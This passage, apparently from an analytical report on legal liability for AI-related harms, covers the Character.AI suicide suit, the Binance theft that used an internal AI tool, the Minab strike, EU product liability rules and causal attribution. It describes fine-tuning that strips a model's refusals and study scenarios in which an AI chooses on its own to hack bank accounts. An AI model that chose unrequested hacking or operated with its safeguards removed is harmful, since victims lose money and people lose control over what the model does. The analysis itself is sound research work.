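Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No court decided who was right. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its founders and Google. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or seek to reopen the case.

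The ruling therefore shows that a claim against an upstream company can survive an early challenge, but not that it would succeed at trial. Even a verdict against Google wouldn't have made the death a frontier-specific harm. The alleged defect was the chatbots' humanlike manner, which led Sewell to read too much into what they wrote. That defect concerns design and propensity, and the component-part rule didn't require Garcia to show that an older model would have been safer.

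### When someone else acts in between

Upstream developers can often point to a later act by someone else, such as a criminal's decision to attack. Lawyers call this an intervening act, or a superseding cause if it relieves the earlier party of liability. American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, with exceptions, and the settlement left undecided whether it was one in Character.AI's case.

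Under section 449 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, an intervening act, even a crime, doesn't relieve someone of liability if the likelihood of that act was what made their conduct negligent. A locksmith who leaves a customer's keys in an unlocked van can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar. Likewise, if a developer had a duty to stop its model from helping hackers, a hack by a customer is what that duty was meant to prevent.

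Much then depends on *foreseeability*, meaning whether a reasonable person in the developer's position would have expected this kind of harm. A developer that has tested its model for hacking and published the scores can hardly claim that hacking was unforeseeable. This could discourage testing, although a court may also treat the failure to test as negligent. Foreseeability also depends on how specifically the harm is described, since almost any developer can foresee that someone will misuse its model for fraud, but very few can foresee a particular fraud against a particular bank.

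Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that frontier developers should remain responsible for harm that others do with their systems. They cite nuclear power, where operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if the operators' security was inadequate. The comparison fits stolen weights well, because a developer guards its weights much as an operator guards a reactor. It fits open-weight models less well, because the developer can no longer secure the weights once it has published them, although the decision to publish may have been careless.

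They also point out that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, even where common practice is worse. In 1932, a court found a tugboat owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver on board. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court reasoned that a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. A developer therefore can't rely on its competitors' weak safeguards to prove that its own were adequate. But it could point to a competitor's equally capable model to argue that better safeguards would not have prevented the harm.

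### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The public account comes mainly from Binance, which was both the victim and the deployer of the AI tool involved. Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) gives the sequence:

1. In June, an employee who worked on digital wallets downloaded software that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who was on the wallet team.
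2. In September, a second engineer downloaded malicious code after an interview for a fictitious job.
3. On 20 October, the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they used one wallet developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to start the theft.

The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea rejected the accusation.

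In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argued that the hack was new because the victim had AI, not because the attacker did. He said every other step was a classic technique and "none of it required a model". By contrast, Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, told Yahoo Finance that AI was making hacking "so much easier now", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

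Segal's account fits the published sequence of events better. Zhao's remark may be true of hacking in general, but Binance's report doesn't describe the attackers using any AI of their own. They may have used AI without leaving traces. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, notes that the personal photos and videos behind the fake job offer could have been AI-generated, though Binance's report leaves this unclear.

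The headline of Landymore's article overstates AI's role in another way. The employee in June was trying to install an AI coding tool and instead clicked a malicious advertisement for a tampered version of Homebrew, an ordinary program for installing software. The AI tool was the reason for the download, but it did not help the attackers at that point.

The published accounts don't identify the model behind the internal tool or describe what the tool did on 20 October. If it ran commands on other people's computers using permissions Binance had given it, a simple script with the same permissions might have worked just as well. If it found a route through the network that the attackers had missed, the model's capability would matter much more. Rerunning that step with an older model and with no model would help show which of these happened.

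Even if the step needed a frontier model, Binance controlled most of the precautions. It chose what the tool could access and, according to Segal, had granted an overly broad deployment permission. Segal recommends running unfamiliar code only on a virtual machine, a free simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. That would probably have stopped the September step. The model's developer, if it was a separate company, may have been unable to distinguish the attackers' commands from an engineer's ordinary work.

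### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The Pentagon had entered the site into Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that reportedly ran Claude at the time.

The fullest account of the causes comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what they said. US databases still listed the compound as a military site, although walls had apparently separated the school from the neighbouring base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. Maven then returned the site as a recommended target for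 the first day. Some users had expected Maven to flag out-of-date records, though it isn't clear why.

Everyone in the chain had some reason to blame someone else. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts said the government was primarily responsible for the data. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that checks the intelligence for inconsistencies, and it has reportedly caught some already. This suggests that the safeguard was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that its absence was a defect.

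Anthropic seems to have known least. *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (Stan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, its chief executive, did not know what role Claude had played. According to *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Amodei also told Bloomberg that such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human kept the final decision.

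Amodei's uncertainty is understandable, since a military customer has good reasons not to share its targeting records, but it weakens any claim that the upstream developer can supervise how such a customer uses the model. Human approval is also an incomplete safeguard. More than 1,000 targets were hit in the first 24 hours, and the officials said this pace left less time for extra checks. A person who has little time and wrongly believes that the software has checked the records may approve almost any target.

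Claude's role inside Maven has not been published, so any judgement about how much frontier capability contributed to the harm depends on assumptions about what Claude did. A much older program given the same wrong record would also have returned the school as a target. AI's speed may have mattered more, because it cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. A more capable model might have prevented the strike if it had been told to look for contradictions and had access to the analyst's notes or commercial satellite images. In that case the harm came partly from failing to use a capability.

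A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, and that its failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". This finding concerns a state, not Palantir or Anthropic, and rests on a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction. The Pentagon had not published its own inquiry by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

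### Proof under Europe's new product liability rules

In each of these disputes, outsiders lack the records they would need to prove what the AI did. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) is meant to reduce that problem. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The EU also planned a separate AI Liability Directive but abandoned it in 2025.

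Injured people must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If they show that their claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court also presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes.

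A broader presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court presumes whatever was shown to be likely unless the company disproves it.

Suppose a medical chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a patient who follows the advice suffers kidney failure. If the patient proves the defect, and kidney failure is typical of that overdose, the court presumes that the chatbot caused it. The company can rebut this presumption with evidence that the kidneys had already failed. It cannot rebut it by showing that an older chatbot would have recommended the same dose, because the relevant comparison is with a chatbot free of the defect. A ruling in the patient's favour would therefore not be evidence that the harm was frontier-specific.

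The directive also covers defective components, so a patient could sue the developer of the underlying model as well as the chatbot company. The developer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the chatbot rather than from the model. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or loss of non-professional data, so Binance couldn't use the directive to recover its losses.

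### Models that someone else has changed

Responsibility is hardest to divide when the model used to cause harm is an altered version of another company's model. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a model that refuses to write malicious code. A hobbyist fine-tunes it until it stops refusing, someone else offers the altered version as a cheap online service, and a gang uses that service to attack a bank. The company built a model capable of writing malicious code and the hobbyist removed its refusals, but neither dealt with the gang.

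The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models can pass to someone who modifies a model, but only if the modification is large. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties are limited to the modification.

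If the original model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold for becoming a provider is 10^25. Fine-tuning away refusals might take 10^20, a hundred-thousandth of that. A hobbyist who did this would not become a provider, although the change could matter more for public safety than a year of ordinary training. Computation is easy to measure, but it poorly reflects how much danger a modification adds. A separate rule, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, depends on what changed instead. Under that rule, a company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies the system or gives another system a high-risk purpose.

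The Product Liability Directive uses a test closer to a measure of danger. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market, counts as its manufacturer. Where no product safety rule sets a different test, a modification is substantial if it increases the risk and changes the product's performance or purpose in a way that the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment. That last condition could have an odd result for AI, because careful developers predict in their risk assessments that people will remove the safeguards. The hobbyist might therefore argue that the change was foreseen and so was not substantial.

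The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. This exemption would probably protect the hobbyist but not the person who sells access to the altered model. It is less clear whether it would protect a company that publishes weights for free and earns money from related services.

Distillation raises a different difficulty because a company that trains its own model on a frontier model's answers may reproduce some of that model's abilities without having its weights. Treating the frontier developer as a supplier would be strange if it had forbidden this. The ruling in Garcia's case supports this by analogy, since Google would not have been a component maker if others had merely used similar technology that it had made public. Yet the distilled model might not have existed without the frontier one, so the frontier developer's work could still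 be a but-for cause of the harm. The developer's responsibility would then depend on a narrower question, such as whether it had ignored obvious signs of copying.

An investigator can usually find out where the dangerous ability came from by testing the original and the altered model on the same task, with the original's refusals switched off. These results are invented:

| Original, without refusals | Altered model | Likely source of the ability |
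|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40 | 25 of 40 | The original, and the modifier only removed the barrier |
| 1 of 40 | 25 of 40 | The modifier's training, or the model it was distilled from |
| 12 of 40 | 25 of 40 | Both |

The first row points towards the developer's decision to publish and the modifier's decision to strip the safeguards. In the second row, the original developer has a much better defence, because its model could hardly do the task. The result doesn't settle who is at fault, but it prevents an investigator from blaming the original developer for an ability that someone else added.

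### Why shares of the harm can add up to 300 per cent

Suppose thieves steal $9 million using a frontier model, a harness and a stolen password. The theft would have failed if any one of these had been missing, so each is a but-for cause of the whole $9 million. Adding the three figures gives $27 million, or 300 per cent of the harm. Each figure correctly measures the harm that would have been avoided without that factor, but the total counts the same $9 million three times.

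The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, makes the shares add up to 100 per cent. Each factor's share is the average harm it adds when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining. Three factors have six possible orders. In each order, the first two factors add nothing and the last adds $9 million. Each factor comes last in two of the six orders, so its average is $3 million, or one third of the harm.

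That calculation compares the frontier model with no model. If the thieves could have stolen $6 million with a widely available model, the frontier model adds $3 million when it joins last and nothing otherwise, so its average contribution is $1 million.

| Factor | Harm that needed it, compared with no model | Shapley share | Harm that needed it, compared with a widely available model | Shapley share |
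|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | $9 million | $3 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Harness | $9 million | $3 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Stolen password | $9 million | $3 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Total | $27 million | $9 million | $21 million | $9 million |

Changing the baseline cuts the frontier model's share from 33 to 11 per cent, so a Shapley share reported without its baseline is almost useless.

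The shares also depend on how finely the investigator divides the factors. If the investigator counts the harness as two necessary programs instead of one, the model's share in the first calculation falls from a third to a quarter, although nothing about the theft has changed. If one company supplied both the model and the harness, its share is two thirds when the investigator counts them separately and half when they count as one factor. A company's lawyers could easily choose the division that favors their client.

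More seriously, the method does not account for fault, including who intended the theft, who could have foreseen it, who owed the victim a duty, and who could have easily prevented it. If the thieves count as a fourth necessary factor, they get a quarter of the harm, the same share as the person who wrote the harness. A power company that kept the server running would also get an equal share if it counted as a necessary factor. The method also requires an estimate for every combination of factors, which means eight estimates for three factors and 1,024 for ten.

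Courts divide damages among defendants mainly by fault, but this division often doesn't limit how much the victim can collect from any one of them. Under the EU directive, the victim can claim the full amount from any liable company, and the companies settle the shares between themselves. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce that amount, although the victim's own fault can. American states differ on whether one defendant may have to pay the others' shares.

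It is more useful for an investigator to list the precautions each party in the chain could have taken, what each precaution would have cost, and how much of the harm it would have prevented. The shares of harm prevented can also add up to more than 100 per cent, but the list shows where a small effort would have helped most.

### How people assign cause between a human and an AI

Judges and juries rely partly on common sense to decide what caused a harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied these common-sense judgments in five experiments with British and American participants. Participants read a version of the same story, in which a person and an AI both contribute to hacking bank accounts, then rated each one's causal role and blame on separate scales from 0 to 100.

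The ratings depended heavily on who had chosen to hack.

| Version of the story | Causal rating of the user | Causal rating of the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the accounts | 82 | 62 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 51 | 80 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |

Participants also estimated how likely the loss would have been without each contribution. When the user had ordered the hacking, the estimates were almost the same for the user (24) and the AI (22). Participants apparently saw the two contributions as about equally necessary, yet they gave the user 87 points of blame and the AI 47. This fits the legal view that but-for causation is only part of what determines responsibility.

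They also gave humans higher causal ratings than AIs for the same act. A person who chose to hack after an AI asked for money received a rating of about 93, compared with 80 for an AI that made the same choice after a person asked. The AI that asked for the money received 27, about half the rating of a human who made the same request.

Another experiment added the AI's developer to the story. In one version the developer had found the danger in testing and released the system anyway, and in the other it had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer a large causal role in both, with no significant difference between them. If jurors reason this way, a developer can't expect to improve its position by choosing not to test. Adding the developer also lowered the ratings of the user, especially when the AI had chosen to hack, but hardly affected those of the AI.

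The last experiment matters most for investigators who separate a model from its harness. The story now described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and an agentic tool that carried it out. When the AI had chosen to hack, participants gave the tool 78 points for causing the loss, the model 69 and the user 25. The user had received 51 points for the same actions when the story described the AI as a single system.

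These answers came from online volunteers considering one fictional crime, and jurors would hear much more evidence and argument. Carro and Lagnado also never varied how capable the AI was, so the results can't show whether people blame a frontier model more than an ordinary one. But the results suggest that merely listing more components can make the people involved look less responsible. An investigator who names the model, the harness and the tools separately should describe the human decisions in as much detail, including who set the permissions, who approved each step and who ignored a warning.
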